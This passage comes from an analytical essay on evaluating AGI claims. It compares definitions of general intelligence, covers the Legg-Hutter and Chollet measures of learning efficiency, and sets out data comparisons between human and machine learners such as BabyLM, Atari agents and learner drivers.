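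A grader also has to decide whether notes saved outside the model count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues think looking things up in a database is no substitute for a memory that changes with experience. Someone who only wants to know whether the work gets done might disagree.

### Definitions that ask what a system can learn

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the term AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They define it as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They don't expect a single model to be good at everything, and they write that protein folding and laundry folding should be done by different AIs.

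Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a definition based on learning has an obvious measure, speed, whereas one based on doing needs an endless list of tests. The difference is smaller than they suggest. Nobody can time how fast a system learns every possible task, so an examiner still has to choose a sample, and the system may have had far more preparation for some of those tasks than for others. They acknowledge that they leave "useful" undefined. They also object to measuring progress against people, yet their definition requires a system to exceed people at everything people do.

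The table applies all five definitions to people. The last two columns are estimates based on the wording of each definition.

| Definition | Do or learn | Which tasks count | Untrained adult | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Do | Most paid work | Fails | Fails, though excellent at one job |
| Morris and colleagues | Do, with learning as one of the tasks | Most non-physical tasks | Emerging, if most tasks are specialist | Up to Expert in radiology, Emerging overall |
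| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mostly do | Ten domains of general ability | Loses many of the 30 points that depend most on school | About the same as other graduates |
| Shanahan | Learn | As broad a range as a human | Passes | Passes |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learn | All human tasks and other useful ones | Fails | Fails |

Training changes a person's result on most definitions based on doing. It makes no difference on definitions based on learning, because the radiologist and the untrained adult are much the same kind of learner.

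### Whether people are general at all

Goldfeder and colleagues consider human intelligence specialised, so they reject most definitions of AGI without needing to test a machine. They expect some readers to call this a quarrel over a word, and answer that words matter when they set the goal of a whole field. But the word makes little difference to someone judging a company's claim, because the test would be the same if the company called its system "human-range intelligence".

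In one argument about human limits, Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. He is widely regarded as the greatest player ever and shows how far human training can go, yet it is no longer very hard to write a program that beats him.

Carlsen's losses to computers show a limit on how well people can play chess, but they don't show that human abilities are narrow. How well people can do a task is different from how many kinds of task they can do. Suppose two candidates each solve half of an exam that covers four subjects, with easy and hard questions in each. One solves all the easy questions and none of the hard ones. The other solves everything in two subjects and nothing in the other two. Their totals are equal, but the first is more general, because that candidate can solve everything up to a certain level of difficulty. The height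 of that level is a separate matter, which we could call capability.

The If Anyone Builds It article *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, makes a similar case. It concedes that people can't learn chess as well as the best programs, but notes that Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, couldn't play checkers. It treats generality as a matter of degree, though it admits that nobody has a mature theory of how to measure it. It also argues that because our ancestors never built moon rockets, people must have learned to build them through some broader ability. This counts against the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved for. But building a moon rocket took thousands of specialists and several generations of teachers, and no one person learned all of it.

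#### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 theorem. According to the theorem, any two search methods perform equally well when you average their results over every possible problem. A closely related result applies to prediction.

Suppose a light has been on for ten days and a learner has to predict whether it will be on or off on each of the next three. There are eight possible continuations. A learner who predicts "on, on, on" gets all three days right in one of them, two days right in three, one day right in three and none right in one, which averages 1.5 out of 3. Predicting "off, off, off" or tossing a coin also averages 1.5, so the ten days of experience don't improve the learner's average across the eight continuations.

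The result depends on giving all eight continuations equal weight. Real lights tend to stay on if someone has left them on, and a learner who assumes this will predict better than the coin. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, made this point in 2019. He wrote that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over problems, and that the tasks that matter in our universe don't fit that assumption. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes this passage and also cites Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick, who argue that neural networks succeed partly because physics favours simple patterns, such as symmetry and the tendency of things to affect mainly what is near them.

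So the theorem rules out a learner that beats the others on every conceivable problem, but not one that does well on all the problems a physical world is likely to produce. It doesn't show whether people are learners of this second kind.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. They present this as the same idea in other words, but it is a different argument, and it assumes that each task needs its own share. Someone who has learned to read doesn't have to learn to read again for law and for medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that when tasks have a common structure, learning one can help with another, but they warn that training on conflicting tasks can make a model worse at each. The theorem doesn't determine how much tasks have in common, so that has to be found by experiment.

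#### The share of functions a brain can represent

They next argue that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. A function is any rule that assigns an output to every input. If each input consists of 60 yes-or-no values, there are 2⁶⁰ possible inputs, about a billion billion. Writing down an arbitrary rule that answers yes or no to each input takes one bit per input, enough to fill about 144,000 one-terabyte drives. LeCun puts the number of nerve fibres from one eye at about a million, far more than the 60 values in this example.

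The arithmetic is right, but no computer could store most of these rules either, so by this standard a person, a fruit fly and a data centre are all equally far from general intelligence. Nearly all the rules are also patternless lists that nobody would want to learn.

In a better example from LeCun, which Yampolskiy also quotes, a baby's optic nerve is cut and the fibres are reconnected in a random but fixed order. All the information still reaches the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. Nobody has tried this. If LeCun is right, it is a real limit on human learning, since the scrambled image has just as much structure as the normal one and a different kind of learner could find that structure.

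Some of Chollet's examples of human limits come from experiments. People are good at finding short routes through a set of cities, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining city. This shows a limit on what people do unprompted. It's weaker evidence about what they can learn, because anyone could pick up that rule in a minute. The same goes for another of Chollet's examples, multiplying ten-digit numbers, which most people can do with pencil and paper.

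#### Learning anything, given enough time

Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Universal intelligence is Legg and Marcus Hutter's term for the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. The distinction is sound, and researchers at Hassabis's company make it too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-authored, places human-level AGI on a continuum that ends with Universal AI.

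But Hassabis and Musk went further, according to Goldfeder and colleagues, and argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer, and can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Another weakness of the claim is that no result could count against it. If someone studies chess for 50 years and still loses to a chess program on a phone, a defender can always say that 500 years would have been enough. As Aguilera Briones writes, "A definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed." The comparison with a Turing machine doesn't help much, because a 1980s home computer could also run any program if it had enough memory and time, and running a program that someone else has written isn't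 the same as learning.

A claim about learning becomes testable when it includes a time limit. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast an average person can process the material for a task, then asking whether even 120 years would be enough to learn it. For a machine, the limit could be hours or months. Hassabis defends human generality by pointing to what people can learn, but he defines AGI by what a system can do. Goldfeder and colleagues quote him defining it as a system able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do.

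#### Chollet's comparison with physical fitness

Chollet takes a position between the two camps by comparing the mind with the body. He writes that human physical abilities are general in a limited sense, but that on a broader view people are extremely specialised, as one would expect from how they evolved. A fit person can learn to run, swim, climb and dance, but no training will let anyone breathe under water. Chollet thinks cognition also has a wide range and definite limits. He uses "generality" for the range of tasks within human experience and "universality" for the ability to handle any task that could practically come up in our universe.

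This position fits the evidence best. It accounts for people who learn radiology or Chinese from ordinary teaching and for the failures that LeCun and Yampolskiy list. It also makes the range of things people can learn a standard that a machine could meet or miss.

### What evidence each claim needs

Companies often combine these claims, for instance by citing exam results as evidence that a model can learn any job. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites Chollet's objection that a developer can make a model skilled by using enough training data. A judge can ask the company which of the following it means, then request the matching evidence.

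| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It outperforms people at most paid work | Complete pieces of work from many occupations, compared with the work of people in those jobs, and a record of any human help | Many ordinary jobs for which a well-informed employer would still rather hire a person |
| It matches skilled adults at most cognitive tasks | A task list fixed beforehand, and a percentile among skilled people for each task | Tasks that people can typically do and the system can't |
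| It matches a well-educated adult | Separate scores in all ten domains, with reworded questions in case the model trained on the originals | A score near zero in any domain, whatever the total |
| It can learn whatever people can learn | A record of improvement on unfamiliar tasks from the first attempt, with limits on instruction, practice and time set beforehand | Little or no improvement within limits that are enough for people |
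| It can learn anything, given time | None, until the company names a time limit and a range of tasks | Nothing, as it stands |

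## Measure learning with prior knowledge and practice taken into account

The time a machine takes to learn a new task depends partly on what it already knew, as it does for students, so time alone is not a good measure of how well the machine learns. The best-known formal measure of machine intelligence ignores prior knowledge, but François Chollet proposed a measure in 2019 that takes it into account.

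### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a program. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and then plays again with new ones.

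The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 12 bits to describe counts four times as much as one that takes 14.

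The weights give higher scores to agents that try simple explanations first. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Because the score is a sum across environments, agents also score higher if they do well in many of them. Deep Blue scores very low because it earns a high reward in only one fairly complex environment.

The formula has no term for how the agent acquired its abilities. Suppose the coins in the guessing game nearly always land heads. An agent whose designer built in this fact guesses two heads from the first toss, while a learner loses a few rounds finding out, so the first agent scores higher. Learning quickly also raises the score, and Legg and Hutter point out that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from data. But a high score could come from fast learning or from having little to learn.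 This fits poorly with their remark that dealing with a difficult problem immediately is "a matter of experience, rather than intelligence".

The measure also has a technical problem, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or in theoretical terms on the reference machine. In 2007 Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would hardly affect the scores of highly intelligent agents. But in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective", because the ranking of agents depends on which reference machine is chosen.

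### Why Chollet counts knowledge and practice

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can give a program any level of skill if they have unlimited prior knowledge or training data to put into it. They can write the solution into the program, as a chatbot's programmer does by typing in an answer to every expected question, or they can supply more practice. For example, a program could store every situation it has met in a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it would find the most similar stored one and make the same move. With enough stored situations, it would play any video game well, but it would never get better at handling situations unlike those it had stored.

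Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the public getting to play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

In 2019 Chollet thought that neural networks in general worked much like the program with stored moves. That view has not held up well. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, credits newer reasoning models with some ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks. His argument that enough prior knowledge or practice can produce skill without general intelligence still holds, because it doesn't depend on how any particular system works.

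### The measure, term by term

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. In his formal version, a learner practises on a task that presents situations, scores the responses and gives feedback. The learner then produces a skill program, which is a frozen copy of what it has learned about the task. Skill is the program's average score on new situations, which it handles without further help from the learner. On this account, a chess program that plays well shows the intelligence of whatever produced it, which may be a team of engineers.

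The scope is the set of tasks that the judge values and the learner can learn to a required standard. Chollet thinks measuring intelligence makes no sense without choosing a scope, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all environments. For human-like intelligence, he would use tasks that matter to people.

The remaining terms measure information, using the same notion of complexity as Legg and Hutter. The solution is the shortest skill program that reaches the required standard. For example, it might be 1,000 bits long.

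Priors, or P, are the share of the solution that the learner has before any practice. If the solution takes 1,000 bits to write down from scratch, but only 900 for someone with full access to the untrained learner, then the learner already holds the other 100 bits and P is 0.1. Knowledge unrelated to the task adds almost nothing to P.

Experience, or E, is the relevant information that practice provides, again as a share of the solution. Chollet adds it up trial by trial and counts only what the learner hasn't yet absorbed. If a quick learner gets everything it needs from the first 10 of 100 exercises, only those 10 count, whereas all 100 count for a slow learner that needs them all, as some may. The same information can count many times for a slow learner, so E can be greater than 1.

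Generalisation difficulty, or GD, is the share of the solution still missing once you have the untrained learner and the simplest program that handles every practice exercise perfectly. It is zero when that program also passes the test. In Chollet's example, a learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 marked false and 0.15 marked true. The simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true and negative numbers are false. This rule fails on a test point of −0.1, which should be labelled true. A learner that had kept the original points could have noticed that −0.1 is much closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

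The full measure is

I = the average, over all tasks in the scope, of ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)

where θ is the required level of skill and ω is the value the judge places on reaching it. C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice that gets the learner to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum leaves out courses of practice that fail, so a learner that succeeds only half the time gets about half the credit.

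Building in the solution lowers the result in two ways. It raises P, which is in the denominator, and it lowers GD, because less of the solution is missing.

### Three learners with the same final score

Suppose three learners each reach a score of 90 on the same new task. Learner A needs 50 trials. Learner B starts with the same knowledge as A but has to go through A's 50 exercises 100 times, for a total of 5,000 trials. Learner C also needs 50 trials, but its developer wrote most of the solution into it beforehand.

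A starts with 10% of the solution and absorbs the other 90% from the exercises the first time through. The simplest program that fits the exercises omits much of the information in them, so it lacks 60% of the solution. A's result is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.6. B absorbs the same information gradually over a hundred rounds. On average, half of that 90% is still new to B in each round, so its experience is 100 × 0.45, or 45. C starts with 90% of the solution and gets the last 10% from practice.

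| Learner | Trials | Final score | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fast | 50 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B, slow | 5,000 | 90 | 0.1 | 45 | 0.6 | 0.013 |
| C, solution mostly built in | 50 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A skill test ranks all three equal. A count of trials puts B last but can't separate A from C. Chollet's measure puts A far ahead of both, which is the right result for predicting how the three would do on the next new task. The order of B and C depends on how much the developer built in. If C had started with 99% of the solution, GD could be at most 0.01, and C would rank below B.

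Nobody could fill in this table for real learners, because no program can work out the length of the shortest program in every case. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that this length can't be approximated within a fixed margin of error either. The difficulty also depends on the choice of programming language. In his example, 1 bit is missing from a solution of 100 bits, so the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that makes both lengths a million bits greater, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, which is almost 1. Gurevich accepts that one could, at least in principle, choose a language with little built-in information. He thinks the mathematics can inspire Chollet's approach but isn't really its foundation.

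Gurevich also asked Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner, about the measure. Valiant replied that Chollet has a model, but wondered what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. For someone assessing an AGI claim, the relevant phenomenon would be how quickly a system picks up work that nobody prepared it for. They would need to check whether a given test predicts this, and Chollet himself wants test makers to compare results with success at real-world tasks.

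The practical version of Chollet's measure doesn't need the formula. He recommends choosing tasks that both sides can learn, fixing a skill level both can reach, making sure they start with similar knowledge, and then comparing how much practice each needs. This comparison can separate A from B. C shouldn't take the test, because it starts with more knowledge than the test assumes.

Researchers can also vary generalisation difficulty without calculating it. In *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) trained a small model on Sudoku-like puzzles with changing rules. They then tested it on new puzzles, new combinations of rules, pairs of rules it had never seen together and rules it had never seen at all. On new combinations, the model solved 99% of puzzles when it received a symbolic description of the rules and 95% when it received two solved examples.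 On unseen rules whose components had never occurred together in training, the description left the model worse off than no information, while the examples still helped. Researchers should therefore report how new the tasks in a learning test are, because the method that works better on slightly new tasks can work worse on very new ones.

### Which prior knowledge should count

Chollet divides what people are born with into reflexes, learning strategies and knowledge about the world, and he wants a test of intelligence to correct only for the knowledge. Reflexes matter only to someone building an artificial body. Learning strategies, which may include the assumptions that events have causes and that things change continuously in space and time, are what the test is meant to measure, so correcting for them would remove the intelligence from the result. The test should correct for knowledge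 about the world because a developer can add more of it without producing a better learner.

Chollet admits in a footnote that strategies and knowledge are hard to separate. His example is the brain's system for navigating in two dimensions, which could count as either. The formula doesn't separate them, because P covers the whole untrained learner, including its rules for learning. A very general strategy would hardly affect P because it contains little information about any one solution, but a strategy that suits only a few kinds of task could affect it a lot.

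The distinction is even harder to draw in language models. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), researchers trained models on chess, web text and a text notation for molecules, but withheld the training signal for one skill in each. They restored the signal at different stages and measured how much data the model then needed to learn the skill. Once a model had made enough progress on everything else, it needed only 24% to 38% as much data as a model starting from scratch. In chess and web text, each further unit of general progress, on the researchers' scale, cut the data needed about tenfold.

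The results could mean that the general training taught these models part of the skill, or that it made them better learners. So a judge who counts all of a model's general training as prior knowledge will count some learning ability against it, while one who counts none of it will give the model credit for skill that the developer trained into it. Neither policy is obviously wrong, but the judge should state which one they used.

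#### Core Knowledge as common ground

Measuring prior knowledge exactly is impractical, so Chollet avoids part of this problem by proposing tests that rely only on knowledge people are born with. Developers can also give this knowledge to a machine. A test that used words, arrows or chess pieces would favour whichever person or machine had seen them before.

For the list of innate knowledge, he relies on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology with four parts:

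- Objects hold together, continue to exist when out of sight and affect one another by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has a basic geometry, including distance, direction and the difference between inside and outside.

Chollet acknowledges that psychologists aren't certain exactly what knowledge is innate. He argues that the list must be short, because evolution can encode only a little information in genes, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time.

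Critics doubt that real tests use only the knowledge on Chollet's list. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, examined the first ARC-AGI test, a set of puzzles Chollet built on these principles. Some puzzles require the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", which aren't on his list. It is also unclear how far a test may build on the list. Addition leads to multiplication, multiplication to division, and division to prime numbers, which no infant knows.

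Gangloff and Hůla object that the puzzles follow human visual conventions, such as treating touching cells as one object and colours as categories, so a good score may partly reflect familiarity with these conventions. Aguilera Briones sees a risk that such a test measures only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

The points about hidden knowledge are persuasive, and they also apply to people, as the Kpelle farmers' card sorting showed. Basing puzzles on Core Knowledge reduces the advantage that either side gets from earlier learning, but no puzzle removes it entirely.

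### When the slower learner ends up better

The most efficient learner may not achieve the most in the end. Legg and Hutter imagine an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points per round and keeps using it. Another agent explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 points in each, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the first agent leads by 90 points to 36. They are level after 640 rounds, and after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900.

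Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses a similar example to argue against defining intelligence as learning efficiency. One student learns very quickly but slows down after mastering 90% of the material, while another starts slowly but is faster over the last part. Most real subjects have no definite end, so Chen asks at what point we should compare the two. He also notes that children learn better than adults in many studies, so the definition would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. However, Chen wrongly describes Chollet's definition as assuming unlimited data, which is nearly the opposite of Chollet's position.

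Chollet partly answers this with a second version of the measure. The version above uses a fixed standard and gives no extra credit for exceeding it. The second uses the highest skill the learner can reach and the practice needed to reach it. Suppose one learner stops at 80 points with P + E equal to 1, and another reaches 95 with P + E equal to 2. If the difficulty and the value per point are the same, the first scores 80 and the second 47.5. But the judge also sets ω, the value of each level of skill. If 95 points makes a safe surgeon and 80 doesn't, ω should be high enough at 95 that the second learner scores much higher than the first.

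So the formula can account for people who develop late, but only after someone decides how much their extra skill is worth. A simpler remedy is to publish the whole learning curve, or at least the practice needed to reach several levels. This would make it easy to recognise a machine that reaches a trainee's standard faster than people do but never reaches a specialist's. The children are less of a problem, because an adult's greater knowledge is a real advantage that the judge can report as skill.

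### Examples, time, energy or money

Chollet's measure counts information, but he lists computation, time, energy and risk as other things a measure could count. The choice can change which learner scores higher. If learner A is a person who spends a week on 50 trials and learner B is a program that completes 5,000 in an hour, A is more efficient with examples and B is faster.

A system can also buy skill with computing power. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first ARC-AGI test in 2024, at an estimated computing cost of $346,000. Pfister and Jud argue that it did so by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations. This works when a solver can check each guess against worked examples before answering. They point out that most problems outside such puzzles don't allow this. A doctor, for example, can't try thousands of treatments on one patient. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026),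 a survey of work on these tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency.

Legg and Hutter would not count the amount of computation a system uses when measuring its intelligence. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. That is a fair point about the meaning of the word, but heavy computation is still useful evidence. It may show that a system searched through possibilities where a person would have understood the problem, and the search may fail on the next task.

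Another way to rank learners is by how efficiently they use energy. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, divides the useful information a system gains by the energy it uses in learning. In his toy example, an agent sees two bits, only one of which matters. A learner that keeps only the relevant bit and one that memorises every combination both score 100% in training. The first is 50% more efficient and succeeds in all of the varied test environments, compared with 54% for the memoriser.

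Comparing people and machines this way takes more care. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, with training runs that use megawatt-hours of electricity. It warns that such comparisons are meaningful only if researchers state what they included.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes dividing the skill gained by the sum of the data, energy, development and time used. Since an hour and a kilowatt-hour have no common unit, someone has to decide how much weight each gets, and different weights can produce a different winner. The ARC Prize Foundation counts only the moves a test-taker makes in an unfamiliar game. This makes people and machines easy to compare, but it leaves out reasoning between moves, however much computation that reasoning takes.

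All of these measures assign a score of zero to a system that has stopped learning, however capable it is. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) argues that a language model with fixed parameters and fully predictable output can be intelligent in a field where it reliably gives correct answers. Djordjevic similarly treats capability and efficiency as separate quantities. An employer with a stable, well-defined job may reasonably care only about capability. But a company that claims its system can learn any job should report how much practice the system needed to reach a stated level of skill, what it knew beforehand, and how much time, computing and money the learning took.

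## Count the experience each side brings to the test

How much prior experience a learner has depends on when we start counting. A teenager starts practicing driving at the first lesson, but has already watched traffic from the back seat for years. A language model may pick up a new task from three examples, but only after training on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. The model looks very slow if we compare its entire training with the person's last few hours of practice, and brilliant if we compare its three examples with the person's years of school.

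### Words heard and tokens read

Language is the easiest kind of experience to count. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a rough upper limit of a million words a month for the speech a child hears. At that rate, a child hears about 60 million words by the age of five and more than 200 million by twenty. Someone who also reads two or three books a week might reach 400 million. Children who grow up around much less talk hear perhaps 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by the age of five.

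Developers count a model's training text in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Frank compared people's exposure to language with that of OpenAI's GPT-3, trained on 500 billion tokens, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained on about a trillion. These models had received at least a thousand times as much language as the most literate adults, and up to about 100,000 times as much as a child.

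Training sets have grown since then. In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that the latest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and that a person takes in about 200 million by adulthood, a difference he calls close to a millionfold. A training set of 10 trillion tokens is 25,000 times what Frank's keen reader takes in, and one of 100 trillion is 500,000 times what Patel's average person does. In a 2025 talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, Frank updated his own estimate of the gap to at least 1,000 to 10,000 times, and sometimes as much as a million times.

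According to *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Frank's upper estimate of 12 million words a year, that comes to 1.1 trillion words, which is about as much text as Chinchilla was trained on and low for a current model.

These ratios compare what each side received, but the two sides ended up with different skills. A large model can discuss contract law in dozens of languages, which no 20-year-old can do. Some of the extra text gave the model that breadth. A fairer test trains a model on about as many words as a child encounters and measures what it learns.

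### What a model learns from a child's share

BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, does roughly this. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder category. At Frank's upper estimate, a child hears 100 million words in a little over eight years.

One of the main tests uses pairs of sentences such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries in the 2025 round did about as well on these pairs as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They still fell short of people on a set of language-understanding tasks.

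The latest round, in 2026, shows the same unevenness. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English grammar score after training on about 100 million words was 80.75% in early May. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading entries in the 10-million-word category on 8 September. They scored between 67% and 73% on grammar, and between 36% and 41% on questions about everyday physical actions and uses of objects, where guessing would give 37.5%. An AI research system built by Yang's team ran the experiments behind the top entry.

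A model can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but very little common sense about the physical world. Even on grammar, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) found in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that models trained on realistic material generally don't reach human level.

A result about in-context learning matters more for judging claims about learning. The organisers of the 2025 round wanted to test entries through their input alone, because this takes less computing than further training. They had to drop the plan because the models had seen too little text to learn reliably from their input. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the internal mechanism for in-context learning develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Frank points out that a child who has heard few words can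 still learn a new board game at school. With current training methods, a model apparently needs a lot of data before it can learn from a few examples.

BabyLM's word limit also doesn't account for repetition or the kind of text used. Entrants may train on their text ten times, so 100 million words can become a billion words of exposure. The organisers at first set no limit on repetition, arguing that people can return to their memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that an infant hears the data only once. Bazin and colleagues also note that the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word category was trained without any speech addressed to children.

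Entrants can also borrow experience from a larger model, whose own training doesn't count towards the limit. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) had a large language model summarise and translate their training text. With this and a change in how their model splits up words, they scored 11 points above their starting point and led the multilingual category when they submitted. A child with a good textbook has a similar advantage, since someone else has already read and condensed the material.

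### Play time on a video game

The gap has closed in at least one well-studied case involving action rather than language. In 2015 DeepMind reported a system that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score. It played each game for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. The professional games tester who provided the human scores had practised each game for about two hours, so the system had roughly 450 times as much play.

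By 2021 EfficientZero, a system from researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of California, Berkeley, needed only two hours of play to learn each game. Its median score across 26 games was 109, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human tester scores 100. It learned to predict what would happen next in a game and searched through those predictions before moving, so it used extra computation in place of extra play.

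EfficientZero's result challenges the claim that people always learn from less practice. The system started each game knowing nothing about ladders or enemies, while the human tester had a lifetime of such knowledge. But the tester was not a champion player, and AI researchers had spent years refining their methods on these same games. That experience should be counted on the system's side, even though the two hours of practice don't include it.

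Rachit Dubey and colleagues at Berkeley measured how much the knowledge people gain over a lifetime helps them play an unfamiliar game. In 2018 they built a simple game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door, then made versions in which players couldn't rely on some of that knowledge. In some versions they drew the objects as plain blocks or gave them misleading appearances. In others they hid which parts of the screen were objects, or changed how ladders and gravity worked. People finished the original in about two minutes but needed more than twenty when some of their prior knowledge no longer helped. Machines weren't using that knowledge to begin with and "plod along in exactly the same way", in the words of Slashdot's *Why Humans Learn Faster Than AI*.

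A tenfold slowdown is large, but much smaller than the 450-fold gap of 2015. The games differ, so we can't just divide one number by the other. The players also kept a lot of knowledge that redrawing the game could not remove, such as the idea that a game has a goal and that the arrow keys probably move something. Dubey's experiment shows that prior knowledge explains a good part of human speed on new games, but not whether it explains all of it.

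*The value of conceptual knowledge* (Davies and Sankar, 2026) explains mathematically why such knowledge replaces practice. In the paper's example, a farmer who knows that two fertilisers both supply nitrogen can apply them together and learn how well both work from one trial, while a farmer who treats them as unrelated has to try each one separately. Davies and Sankar prove that a learner who knows more of the relevant concepts can do equally well with fewer observations, especially when a few concepts explain most of what happens. They also prove that the advantage of using concepts to choose trials disappears as the number of observations grows without limit, so a learner with enough data can reach the same answer without the concept.

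### The learner driver

In his interview with Patel, Sutskever cited LeCun's point that people learn to drive after about 10 hours of practice. Patel puts the figure at about 20 in his essay. Companies that build self-driving cars have used vastly more driving data, so a teenager learns from far less experience if we count only driving practice.

A 16-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has spent about 93,000 hours seeing, moving and judging distances before the first driving lesson. The 20 hours of lessons add about 0.02% to that. Patel accepts that this experience counts but maintains that the total is still 1,000 to 10,000 times less than Waymo and Tesla have needed. He gives no figures for either company, so the ratio is hard to check.

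Childhood may not supply much of what a driver needs, though. Sutskever recalled being excited about cars at five and thinks he could already recognise them well enough to drive, even though a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. Sutskever thinks evolution probably gave people a lot for vision, hearing and movement, which would explain how a child sees so well after so little experience. If so, the 93,000 hours leave out the most valuable part of the teenager's preparation, which nobody can convert into hours of driving practice.

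The teenager also has a kind of feedback that most training methods lack. According to Sutskever, a learner can tell immediately how well they are driving and correct mistakes without waiting for a teacher's grade. A reinforcement-learning task ends with a single grade. Engineers can supplement it with a value function, a separate estimate of how well the task is going, but Sutskever said value functions don't yet play a prominent role.

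The usual comparison also leaves out how well each side drives after training. A teenager who has just passed the test is still a beginner, and a company can't put a fleet of driverless cars on the road that drive like beginners. Part of the extra data is needed to meet this higher standard, including practice with events so rare that a learner may never encounter them. A fair experiment would train both sides to the same level, such as passing the same driving test, and report how many hours each needed.

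### Whether evolution was our pretraining

A common defence of the models is that people had pretraining too, in the form of evolution. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe evolution as an outer loop that adjusts the genes, which set up a newborn's brain, and learning during a lifetime as an inner loop that adjusts the brain itself. The outer loop gets very little information because each life counts as only one data point.

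The genome is also small. It has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four possibilities, so each letter carries two bits and the total is about 750 megabytes. Patel's essay gives the size as 3 gigabytes, which allows a full byte per letter, but his argument holds with either figure. He puts the largest models in the terabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. Storing even one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, more than 16,000 times the size of the genome, so the genes can't contain anything like a finished set of weights.

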